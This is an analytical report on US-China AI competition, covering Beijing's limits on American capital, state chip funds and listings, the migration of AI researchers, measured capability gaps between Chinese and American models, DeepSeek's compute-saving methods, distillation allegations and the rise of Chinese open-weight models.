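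The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, then told several companies to refuse American capital unless the government approved it. They included ByteDance and the model developers Moonshot and StepFun, according to The Decoder's *China moves to block tech firms from taking US money*, which cites Bloomberg. Sales of existing ByteDance shares to Americans also need approval, according to Money.bg. Early investors and employees rely on such sales to turn their shares into cash because the company has never gone public.

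Rhodium Group says the US Treasury struggled to justify a review of the American venture firm Benchmark's investment in Manus because the company had moved to Singapore. The proposed rules would cover companies that Chinese people can direct through contracts or ownership, and would take into account where a company does its main business. A Chinese start-up that moves abroad to attract American money therefore risks conflict with both governments. Even if the United States repealed its ban, Beijing could still keep most of the money out.

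### State funds and stock markets

The Chinese state has supplied much of the replacement capital. Chen (2026) describes a technology sector that now thrives on state-backed investment in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*. The three rounds of the national chip fund are the largest pools of money for chips, and their investors include the finance ministry and state-owned banks.

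| Round | Started | Size, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | 139 |
| Second | 2019 | 204 |
| Third | 2024 | 344 |

These sums look smaller beside private spending. Tencent's capital spending in nine months of 2026 equalled nearly half of the third fund, whose managers will invest it over many years. In January 2025 the third fund helped set up a separate 60 billion yuan fund for AI.

American venture investors expect most start-ups to fail and a few to cover the losses, but a Chinese official who loses public money on a failed start-up may have to answer for it. *China’s AI Sector Faces Funding Challenges Amid Growing Competition* (2026), China Money Network's summary of a Fortune commentary, says that state-guided funds favour later-stage companies, while Wang says Beijing has spent the past 18 months pushing money towards early-stage ones. Both may be right if fund managers are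 slow to follow new instructions.

The rest of the investment has come from stock markets. The AI chip designers Moore Threads and MetaX listed in Shanghai within two weeks of each other in December 2025, and several others followed in Hong Kong.

| Company | Business | Listed | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | AI chips | Shanghai, December 2025 | 8.0 billion yuan ($1.1 billion) |
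| MetaX | AI chips | Shanghai, December 2025 | 4.2 billion yuan ($0.6 billion) |
| Biren | AI chips | Hong Kong, January 2026 | HK$5.6 billion ($0.7 billion) |
| Z.ai | AI models | Hong Kong, January 2026 | HK$4.3 billion ($0.6 billion) |
| MiniMax | AI models | Hong Kong, January 2026 | HK$4.8 billion ($0.6 billion) |

Moore Threads' shares closed their first day of trading at more than five times their issue price. The gain went to investors who were allotted shares in the offering, not to the company. But the jump shows that a Chinese chip designer can raise money cheaply. American restrictions are part of the attraction, since they leave Nvidia's customers looking for another supplier.

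The five listings together raised about $3.6 billion. Zhongji Innolight, which makes optical parts for data centres, raised $6.8 billion by itself, according to Reuters' *Ahead of Trump, Xi meeting, investors play both sides of AI divide*. Innolight supplies Nvidia and American cloud companies, so its success depends on the American AI boom. Totals for "Chinese technology listings" are therefore a poor measure of how much money goes into replacing American chips.

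Wall Street banks worked on 19 Chinese high-tech share sales worth $17.2 billion by September 2026, nearly 30% of the sector's total. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley helped list MiniMax. American investors still fund Chinese AI companies through such share sales, but they invest later and have less influence over how the companies use the money.

### What the money buys

China's most notorious failed chip project, Wuhan Hongxin, was founded in 2017. It planned to spend 128 billion yuan on a factory for advanced chips, hired a former senior executive of TSMC and bought an ASML machine, which it then used as collateral for a bank loan. It ran out of money in 2020 and closed without selling a chip. The same year, Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed chip group with heavy debts, defaulted on its bonds. In 2022, anti-corruption investigators opened a case against the head of the national chip fund.

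But a fund can waste a lot of money and still build an industry if one of its large investments succeeds. Unigroup was also the parent of Yangtze Memory, which survived and became a serious competitor in flash memory. State investors supported CXMT through years of losses, and it now has nearly a tenth of the world's DRAM revenue.

More companies have failed in AI, though the failures are much smaller. Wang reports that about 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered in two years. Some investors see a bubble, but she thinks the more likely explanation is industrial policy, as in solar panels and electric cars, where state money drew in too many companies and the survivors became very competitive. The count alone isn't enough to show which explanation is right, because registering a company costs little and many of the 80,000 may never have had a product.

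The comparison with solar panels fits chips less well. A solar company with enough money could buy machines and build another factory, so too much investment produced too many panels and lower prices. Chinese designers of AI chips compete for the same scarce wafers and memory, so funding a tenth designer mostly adds another bidder. It also splits engineers among more software systems, and AI developers have to learn each one. The extra designers offer some protection if Huawei makes a bad choice, and competition may push them all to improve.

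Investment in memory is more likely to increase the number of finished chips, provided that CXMT can get the machines it needs. CXMT sought 29.5 billion yuan from its public offering in 2026, more than twice the 12 billion yuan that Moore Threads and MetaX raised together. Those two companies can hire more engineers with their funds, but they still have to wait for wafers.

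## How the movement of researchers has shifted

Engineers are also scarce, and the US and Chinese governments now restrict where some of them may work. Critics of the American measures argue that investigations and visa bans send Chinese researchers home, where they strengthen the industry the measures are meant to slow. Testing this argument requires deciding who counts as a Chinese researcher and finding out why people moved.

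### Who counts as a Chinese researcher

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, earned his undergraduate degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, then returned to China. He would count as Chinese by undergraduate degree or workplace, but as American by graduate training. The main studies of AI researchers use the country of the undergraduate degree as a proxy for origin, so a student from Shanghai who goes to Berkeley at 18 counts as American.

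Damien Ma and Binyi Yang used this definition in *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026). They traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference.

| Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the authors took their first degree there? | 57% | 13% |
| What share work there? | 41% | 34% |
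| What share of the country's own graduates work there? | 69% | 89% |
| How many more authors work there than graduated there? | −1,729 | +2,145 |

China leads on the first two questions and the United States on the last two. Carnegie calls the last row a net loss and a net gain, but it doesn't count moves made in 2025. The sample was 10,280 authors, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), a Greek news report, so

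10,280 × (34% − 13%) ≈ 2,159,

which is almost exactly the American gain. The figure therefore includes people who moved 20 years ago.

Carnegie also reports that 30 graduates of Chinese universities work in the United States for every graduate of an American university in China, down from 46 in 2022. That ratio depends on the very small number of American graduates in China. Graduates of Chinese universities made up 38% of top AI researchers at US organisations in 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, and Carnegie says their share has since risen by 4 percentage points. At 42%, the sample would contain about 1,470 of them in the United States and about 50 American graduates in China. Some of those 50 may be Chinese citizens who went home after college. The 2022 sample was much smaller, so a few people could have changed its ratio.

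### More graduates, and more who stay

The think tank MacroPolo ran the same exercise for the 2019 and 2022 conferences. The 2019 figures come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), and the others come from Carnegie's tracker.

| Conference | Authors with a Chinese first degree | Share of those working in China | All authors working in China | All authors working in the US |
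|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 37% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | 46% | 57% | 27% | 46% |
| 2025 | 57% | 69% | 41% | 34% |

Sheehan and Zhuang put the US share in 2022 at 42% rather than 46%, so differences of a few points mean little, but the change since 2019 is much larger.

China's share of the authors could rise because its universities produced more of them or because more of its graduates stayed. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all authors who took a Chinese first degree and work in China:

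2022: 46% × 57% ≈ 26%

2025: 57% × 69% ≈ 39%

If the share of graduates who stayed had still been 57% in 2025, the second figure would have been 32%. So about half of the 13-point increase came from Chinese universities supplying a larger share of the field's researchers. American visa policy can hardly explain that half, though it could help explain the rest.

The Economist separately traced almost 4,000 authors from 600 papers at the 2025 conference. It found that nearly 70% of Chinese graduates had stayed in China and that 37% of all the authors worked there, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. It also found that about 35% of the authors at American institutions were Chinese, according to La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*. That would be a fall since 2022, whereas Carnegie found a rise.

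Both counts also miss people who don't publish. American AI companies keep much of their best work private, so conference data probably undercount researchers in the United States. The Economist found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese institution, though the list included designers and marketing staff.

### Where DeepSeek's authors trained

In June 2026, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution updated their study of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek to cover the 356 researchers credited on its seven main papers. They found career records for 271, of whom 145 (53.5%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions. DeepSeek therefore doesn't depend on returnees for most of its staff, although the 80 researchers with some American experience are the most cited group.

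Of the authors who had worked in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China. Johnston and Zegart started with people who had written papers for a Chinese company, so this isn't a return rate for Chinese researchers in general. Someone who took a doctorate at Stanford and stayed at Google would not be included. Many people in the sample had spent little time abroad. According to a Hoover Institution summary, 49 of the 201 authors in the 2025 version of the study had held a research position in the United States, most of them for a year or less.

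### Laws and press reports

Some of the measures that affect researchers are published rules, while others are known only from the press.

| Measure | Basis | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Visa ban, June 2020 | US presidential proclamation | Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to certain institutions |
| US-persons rule, October 2022 | US export regulations | Americans who help advanced Chinese chip factories |
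| $100,000 visa fee, September 2025 | US presidential proclamation | Employers hiring skilled workers from abroad |
| K visa, October 2025 | Chinese regulations | Young foreign scientists and engineers |
| Exit bans over technology, September 2026 | Chinese regulations | Chinese citizens who break technology-export rules |
| Travel limits at Alibaba and DeepSeek, May 2026 | Press reports | Senior AI staff |

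The US-persons rule restricts Americans, but many of the people it affected were born in China. An engineer at a Chinese chip factory who held a US passport had to get a licence, change jobs or give up the passport. The rule can deprive China of experienced staff, but it can also lead someone with ties to both countries to settle in China permanently. BIS later exempted most people working for American and allied companies. The rule doesn't cover ordinary AI research, so an American can still work on a chatbot for ByteDance.

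The 2020 visa ban applies to people from institutions that support "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. The 2025 fee, initially set for one year, applies to new petitions for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. Employers generally don't have to pay it when they hire foreign students already in the United States, so it deters hiring from abroad more than hiring from American universities.

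China has made it easier for foreigners to come. Applicants for the K visa don't need an invitation from an employer, and the government offers large research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The K visa can't explain why Chinese citizens return, because they don't need a visa.

Beijing has made it harder for its own citizens to leave the country. Rules in force since 15 September 2026 let officials bar people from going abroad for breaking technology-trade rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security (Los Angeles Times, *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security*, 2026). The provision sets no maximum length for these bans, according to Macau Daily Times' *China tightens exit controls, citing security and fraud risks*. Officials don't have to tell the person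 about the ban if notice could harm national security or a criminal investigation (ETV Bharat, *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security*, 2026). The Cyberspace Administration says the rules don't target ordinary travellers.

The rules don't ban AI researchers as a group from travelling. Bloomberg had already reported in May 2026 that China was restricting overseas travel by top AI staff at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) attributes those limits to fear that Western companies would poach these staff.

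### Departures after the China Initiative

The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative from 2018 to February 2022 to counter economic espionage. It charged about two dozen academics, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Most of the cases failed, and the department closed the programme because people saw it as treating Chinese Americans as disloyal, Physics World reports.

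The main study of its effect on migration, *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), tracks scientists through their publications. It identified 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent who began their careers in the United States and later left, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. Departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, including a 75% increase after 2018, Ling Xin reported in the South China Morning Post.

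If the 75% increase compares 2021 with 2018, about 1,500 scientists left in 2018. Departures had been growing by about 6.6% a year until then. At that rate, about 1,800 would have left in 2021, about 800 fewer than actually did. But the extra 800 can't all be attributed to the China Initiative, because the visa ban and the pandemic began in the same period and Chinese employers were also improving their offers.

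ICAS, a Washington research institute, reports that 48% of the scientists who left in 2010 went to China, compared with 67% in 2021. These shares give some idea of how much China attracted them, because investigations alone would also drive people to Canada or Singapore.

| Destination | 2010 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| China | About 430 | About 1,760 |
| Elsewhere | About 470 | About 860 |

Departures to China quadrupled, while departures to other countries nearly doubled. This suggests that China's appeal mattered a great deal, though a scientist who felt unwelcome in the United States might also choose China because of family or language.

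China was attracting scientists well before 2018. It began a series of recruitment programmes in 2006, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. Ru, Tang and colleagues studied 1.2 million scholars in a working paper that the centre summarises. They counted 31 ethnically Chinese scientists moving to China from overseas in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*. That count includes people who returned from countries where the US Justice Department had no power over them.

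*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) draws a stronger conclusion than its data allow. It reports that about half of 1,078 US computer science professors of Chinese descent had been hired since 2018, and presents this as a sign that tensions had damaged the ranks of older professors. But it also reports that the number of these professors had grown by about 10% a year. A group growing that fast doubles in about seven years, so about half of its members would be recent hires even if nobody had left.

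### The researchers who stayed

Sheehan and Zhuang followed the same people over time, which better shows who leaves. MacroPolo's 2019 sample included 100 researchers at American institutions whose first degrees were from China. In late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were in other countries. With only 100 people, the true share who went to China could plausibly be from 5% to 18%.

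Few of these researchers went home, although they lived through most of the China Initiative, the visa ban and the pandemic. This is the best evidence against the claim that American restrictions sent large numbers of leading AI researchers back. Even a few returns can matter, since one of the ten was Yang Zhilin. The follow-up came too early to show much effect from the visa fee, and it leaves out anyone who arrived after 2019.

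Early-career researchers seem more willing to leave. According to the Stanford centre, more than 90% of Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later, compared with about 83% of more recent graduates. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found that the rate for AI doctorates was still about nine in ten through 2018. According to ITIF (2026), 89.9% of new computer science PhD graduates in 2024 who were on temporary visas and had firm plans were staying, but that figure covers all nationalities and only the graduates' next step.

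The Economist found a larger change. Among Chinese authors at the conference who had graduate degrees from abroad, the share working in China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*. This does not contradict the earlier finding that 87 stayed, because The Economist counted a new set of authors each time and included people who had studied outside the United States.

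### Push or pull

Carnegie gives two likely reasons why more Chinese graduates now stay in China: the country's AI industry offers them jobs, and American visas are harder to get. InfoCom reports that Ma told an interviewer Chinese pay had come fairly close to Silicon Valley levels. But the conference data show only where people work, not how much each reason matters. The share of graduates staying in China rose faster between 2019 and 2022 than afterwards. The visa ban and the China Initiative could explain the faster rise, but pandemic travel limits would have had the same effect.

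Some studies isolate the effect of US government actions, but they measure research and collaboration, which can decline without anyone moving. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examines investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. After the investigations, scientists who had worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences, and their work had less impact. Cao and colleagues found that Chinese companies on the Entity List lost American co-inventors.

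None of these studies compares Chinese AI researchers in the United States with similar ones in Canada or Britain, which would be a better test of whether American policy led researchers to return to China. Chinese employers can recruit both groups, but only those in the United States faced the China Initiative. If both groups returned at the same rate, American policy would have had little effect.

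The chip controls could have the opposite effect to the visa measures, because a researcher who needs thousands of Nvidia's best chips for an experiment has a reason to stay in California, even if a job in Hangzhou pays well. China's new exit rules may also deter people who want to return but be free to leave again. The rules will also make later data harder to interpret, because a graduate who stays in China may no longer be free to leave.

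## Whether Chinese AI development has slowed

American officials restricted chip exports to China to hold back Chinese AI models. Those models have kept improving, but so have American ones. No one knows how good Chinese models would be without the restrictions. The measured gap between the two countries' models depends on how evaluators define it.

### Months, points and customers

A gap in months is the time since an American model first matched China's current best model. A gap in points is the difference between the two countries' best scores on the same day. A gap in use is the difference in how many people and companies rely on each country's models.

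Suppose the best American score on an index rises by 15 points a year, and China's best model is always four months behind. The gap in points is then always

15 × 4 ÷ 12 = 5.

If American progress doubled to 30 points a year, a developer that stayed four months behind would be 10 points behind.

A five-point gap can also matter more at one level than at another. Suppose a company will only use a model for bookkeeping if it scores above 150. If the leader scores 140 and the follower 135, the company uses neither. At 152 and 147, the leader gets all the work. At 160 and 155, both can do the job, and the company may choose the cheaper one. A cheaper follower could therefore go from having no such customers to having perhaps most of them, while remaining just as far behind the leader.

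The measures also diverge in practice. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. The figures below come from two tables Epoch AI published with the index.

| | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 142.2 | 151.6 |
| Earlier American model with a higher score | OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
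| Months behind | 5 | 5 |
| Best American score at the time | 147.3 | 159.4 |
| Points behind | 5.1 | 7.8 |

The gap in months stayed the same while the gap in points grew by half. The best American score in the last column is GPT-5.5 Pro's, which OpenAI released three days after K2.6. Before then K2.6 was 6.1 points behind, so the gap grew by about a quarter in three days. However, Epoch AI's uncertainty range for K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, so the increase in the points gap since 2025 could be noise.

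Epoch AI's averages show the same mismatch. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones but scored 8 points lower. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate 8 points is almost seven months of progress. The four-month figure is lower because it counts only the time since a closed model first matched the open one's score, and doesn't include how much closed models have improved since then.

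Similarly, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that, on another index, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched an American model from 3.4 months earlier but scored 9 points below the leader. Because new models raise scores in jumps, counting from the nearest American model above or below the Chinese one overstates or understates the gap. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each side's scores and measure the time between the lines.

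### How far behind the models are

American developers have built every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have lagged by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The seven-month average is longer than the four-month lag for open-weight models partly because it includes the early years, when China was further behind. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the open-weight lag at three months and about 7 points.

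*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, covers only the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models of four months earlier. On a simulated attack against a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as an American model nearly seven months older. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It warns that the newer result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that the American models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

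The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. CAISI says President Trump's AI plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese models. CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind in overall ability. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts that model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

| Evaluator | What it compared | Lag |
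|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Its tests differ from the British ones, so the result doesn't show that the gap widened over the summer.

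The choice of test makes a large difference. These are some of CAISI's results, as percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Public software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
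| Unpublished software problems (PortBench) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

Chinese models almost match American ones in mathematics because all four models score close to full marks. The Chinese models do much worse on PortBench, a test CAISI has kept private that asks a model to rewrite a program in another language. Developers can train a model on public test problems, or similar ones, and get a score that overstates how well it handles new work. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost half.

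That post also describes an error in the other direction. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published results. But it tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so its figures measure what those models can do rather than what the public can get them to do.

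### Kimi K3 and the months since

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing a ranking for one kind of coding. Five days later, British and American evaluators published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 did better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but much worse than the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI, the American evaluator, cautions that it based its estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on one set of 41 tasks.

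K3 ranked third in the world in July on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because four American companies had released better models.

In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the same index and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 (Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). That 18-point gap is twice the 9 points between GLM-5.2 and the leader in June, but Artificial Analysis changed its method in between, so the comparison doesn't show that China's lag doubled.

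Epoch AI's May 2026 scores cover more companies on a single scale, but they predate K3, and the DeepSeek model listed is older than V4.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 159.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | February 2026 | 156.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | April 2026 | 156.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April 2026 | 151.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max, preview version (Alibaba) | April 2026 | 150.2 |
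| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | April 2026 | 149.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 |

Three Chinese companies were within two points of one another. When CAISI tested an earlier Kimi model in November 2025, it saw the number of Chinese companies near the top as a sign of growing depth. A rule that delays one company may therefore do little to delay the best Chinese model.

### Getting more from fewer chips

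DeepSeek's V3 shows how developers economise on compute. In its mixture-of-experts design, most layers have 256 small specialised networks, or experts. For each token, a small router picks the eight that look most suitable, and one more expert handles every token. The model therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. A model that used all of them would need

671 ÷ 37 ≈ 18

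times as much arithmetic for each token. The real saving is smaller, because a conventional model wouldn't need 671 billion parameters to be as good as V3.

The design reduces arithmetic but increases traffic between chips, because the experts sit on different chips and the system must send each token to the right ones and collect the results. The H800's slow links made this difficult. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers and scheduled the transfers so that chips could calculate while data was moving.

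DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. An H800 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast, and they take up half the memory. But an 8-bit number can have only 256 values, so rounding errors can ruin a long training run. DeepSeek's engineers gave each small block of numbers its own scale, which stopped one very large value from causing its neighbours to be rounded to zero. They kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision.

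DeepSeek made mixture-of-experts models and 8-bit arithmetic work together at scale on chips with slow links between them. Neither technique began in China. Google researchers had published a large mixture-of-experts model in 2017, and Nvidia also built 8-bit arithmetic into the H100 for American customers.

Scarcity may have pushed other Chinese researchers the same way. Jin and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers for terms related to saving compute, such as compression and memory efficiency. They found that China's output of such papers rose relative to America's after the 2022 controls. However, they counted papers rather than the share of each country's AI papers that were on the subject, so general growth in Chinese AI research would produce a similar rise.

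### Training on American models' answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a better one. Companies routinely use it to make small versions of their own large models. American developers object when rivals do it without permission, and say that Chinese companies have done so on a large scale.

In September 2026, Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of similar conduct. The FBI and two other American agencies made a general accusation against Chinese developers on 8 September. A House Homeland Security Committee report (2026) claims that much of China's apparent progress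 depends on capabilities taken from American models. It adds that American companies help supply the data used to train Chinese models.

Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture.

The number of exchanges measures attempts to copy rather than what the copying achieved, so it can't settle the dispute. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, 200 million exchanges would come to 200 billion tokens, or about 1.4% of the text that DeepSeek used to train V3. That is far too little to teach a model language and general knowledge, but it could matter a great deal in post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason through problems or act as an agent. Post-training needs much less data, but the data must be of much higher quality.

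K3's uneven results are consistent with copying from American models. The Decoder suggests that K3 may be weak on cyber tasks because of distillation, or training on another model's answers. American models often refuse to write attacks on software, so their answers would include few examples of such attacks. But Moonshot may have put less effort into cyber tasks.

Better evidence comes from after American companies tightened their defences against distillation. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date partly because of these safeguards, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. If that is right, Z.ai was depending on American models' answers to develop GLM-5.5. But the explanation comes from one unnamed person and concerns one model, and Z.ai didn't immediately comment.

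If distillation contributed much of China's progress, a steady lag doesn't mean that chip controls had little effect. Chinese developers may have lost ground because they lacked compute and regained it by learning from American models.

### What Chinese developers say about chips

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model has less world knowledge than leading closed models because the company trained it with less compute. Tencent has since told investors that its next model will take longer to train.

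Moonshot's concerns are known publicly only from unnamed sources. One person who knows its operations told Reuters that the company usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The person said capacity in China couldn't make up the shortfall, and that Kimi K4 could slip to around mid-2027.

These statements deserve some caution, because a company that falls behind would rather blame US export controls than its own work, and one that wants the controls lifted has a reason to complain about them. But the Chinese government likes to present Chinese AI as self-reliant, which makes it awkward for companies to admit the shortage. DeepSeek's remark about V3.2 is the most persuasive because it appears in a technical document as an explanation of a specific weakness.

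Moonshot's releases had not slowed by July 2026. It released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, in keeping with its six-month schedule. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, says that a lack of compute leaves researchers at Chinese companies less free to test new ideas. A company short of compute can stay on schedule by cancelling experiments to protect its main training run, and the harm may not appear until its next generation of models.

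### Why Chinese developers publish their models

A developer short of chips has a particular reason to publish a model's weights, because anyone who downloads the model runs it on their own hardware. The developer earns nothing directly from those users, but it builds a reputation, and outside engineers improve the model. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official American and Chinese models with 1,792 versions modified by other people. The best of these repeatedly equalled or beat the originals on standard tests, especially among small models.

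The House committee describes open weights as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state money, to make other countries dependent. It also admits that American customers choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model matches them on price and performance. Chinese companies could have released open weights for those commercial reasons without direction from Beijing.

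Chinese models can be much cheaper to use than American ones. UK AISI's researchers spent about $85 on a long cyber test with Anthropic's Opus models. They estimate the cost at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, depending on the test.

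Lower prices attract customers only once a model is good enough. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. By their account, Chinese models became good enough for customers in the same summer that K3 dropped from third to ninth in the rankings.

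The House committee says American businesses already use Chinese models widely, though much of the use is hard to track. For example, Jin and colleagues found almost no mention of Qwen or DeepSeek in American patents, although researchers at American companies discuss them in their papers. This may be because lawyers prefer not to name a Chinese model in a legal document.

#### Did the controls cause the shift to open models?

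Jin and colleagues looked for a link between American policy and Chinese interest in open models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted forks, which are copies that users make of a project to use or change it. The study covers the weeks around four American measures: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and the controls of December 2024.

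Around these events, developers the study associates with China made 0.143 more forks, or copies, per week of each project related to language models, which is about one extra copy every seven weeks. Developers it associates with the United States made 0.012 more per week, or about one extra copy every year and a half.

The result could be a response to the controls. Jin and colleagues describe it only as an association, and there are good reasons not to treat it as proof that the controls caused it.

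- The study guesses a developer's country from the time of day. It assigns copies made up to hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub's public records use Greenwich time, so the "Chinese" hours also include the European working day and the morning in New York.
- Other events happened in the same weeks. DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024, within five weeks of that month's controls, and many programmers would have copied language-model projects then whatever Washington had done.
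- The CHIPS Act mainly subsidises American factories. An increase after it is harder to explain as a reaction to losing chips.
- Chinese developers also copied many American open models, so a rise in forks doesn't necessarily mean a move to Chinese ones.

The study also compares language-model projects with other software, which helps to rule out causes that affect all programming, such as public holidays, but not the effect of news about language models. A comparison with developers in India or Brazil, who saw the same model releases without facing the same controls, would be more convincing. The study also notes that Chinese policy had encouraged open collaboration since 2015, well before the chip controls.

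### Can efficiency replace compute?

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute allow a rough test. It puts GPT-5, from August 2025, at 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, at 5.8 × 10²⁴, about 11 times less. The compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. If ability depended on compute alone, a developer with 11 times less would be

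ln(11.4) ÷ ln(4.1) = 2.43 ÷ 1.41 ≈ 1.7 years

behind. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 points less. Better methods, distillation or both made up for more than a year's worth of compute.

Much of that help was available to everyone, because reaching a given level of performance takes less compute each year. Epoch AI calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and these figures leave out the failed runs and experiments behind each model. American companies almost certainly spent more on that work, and followers can learn from its results without paying for it.

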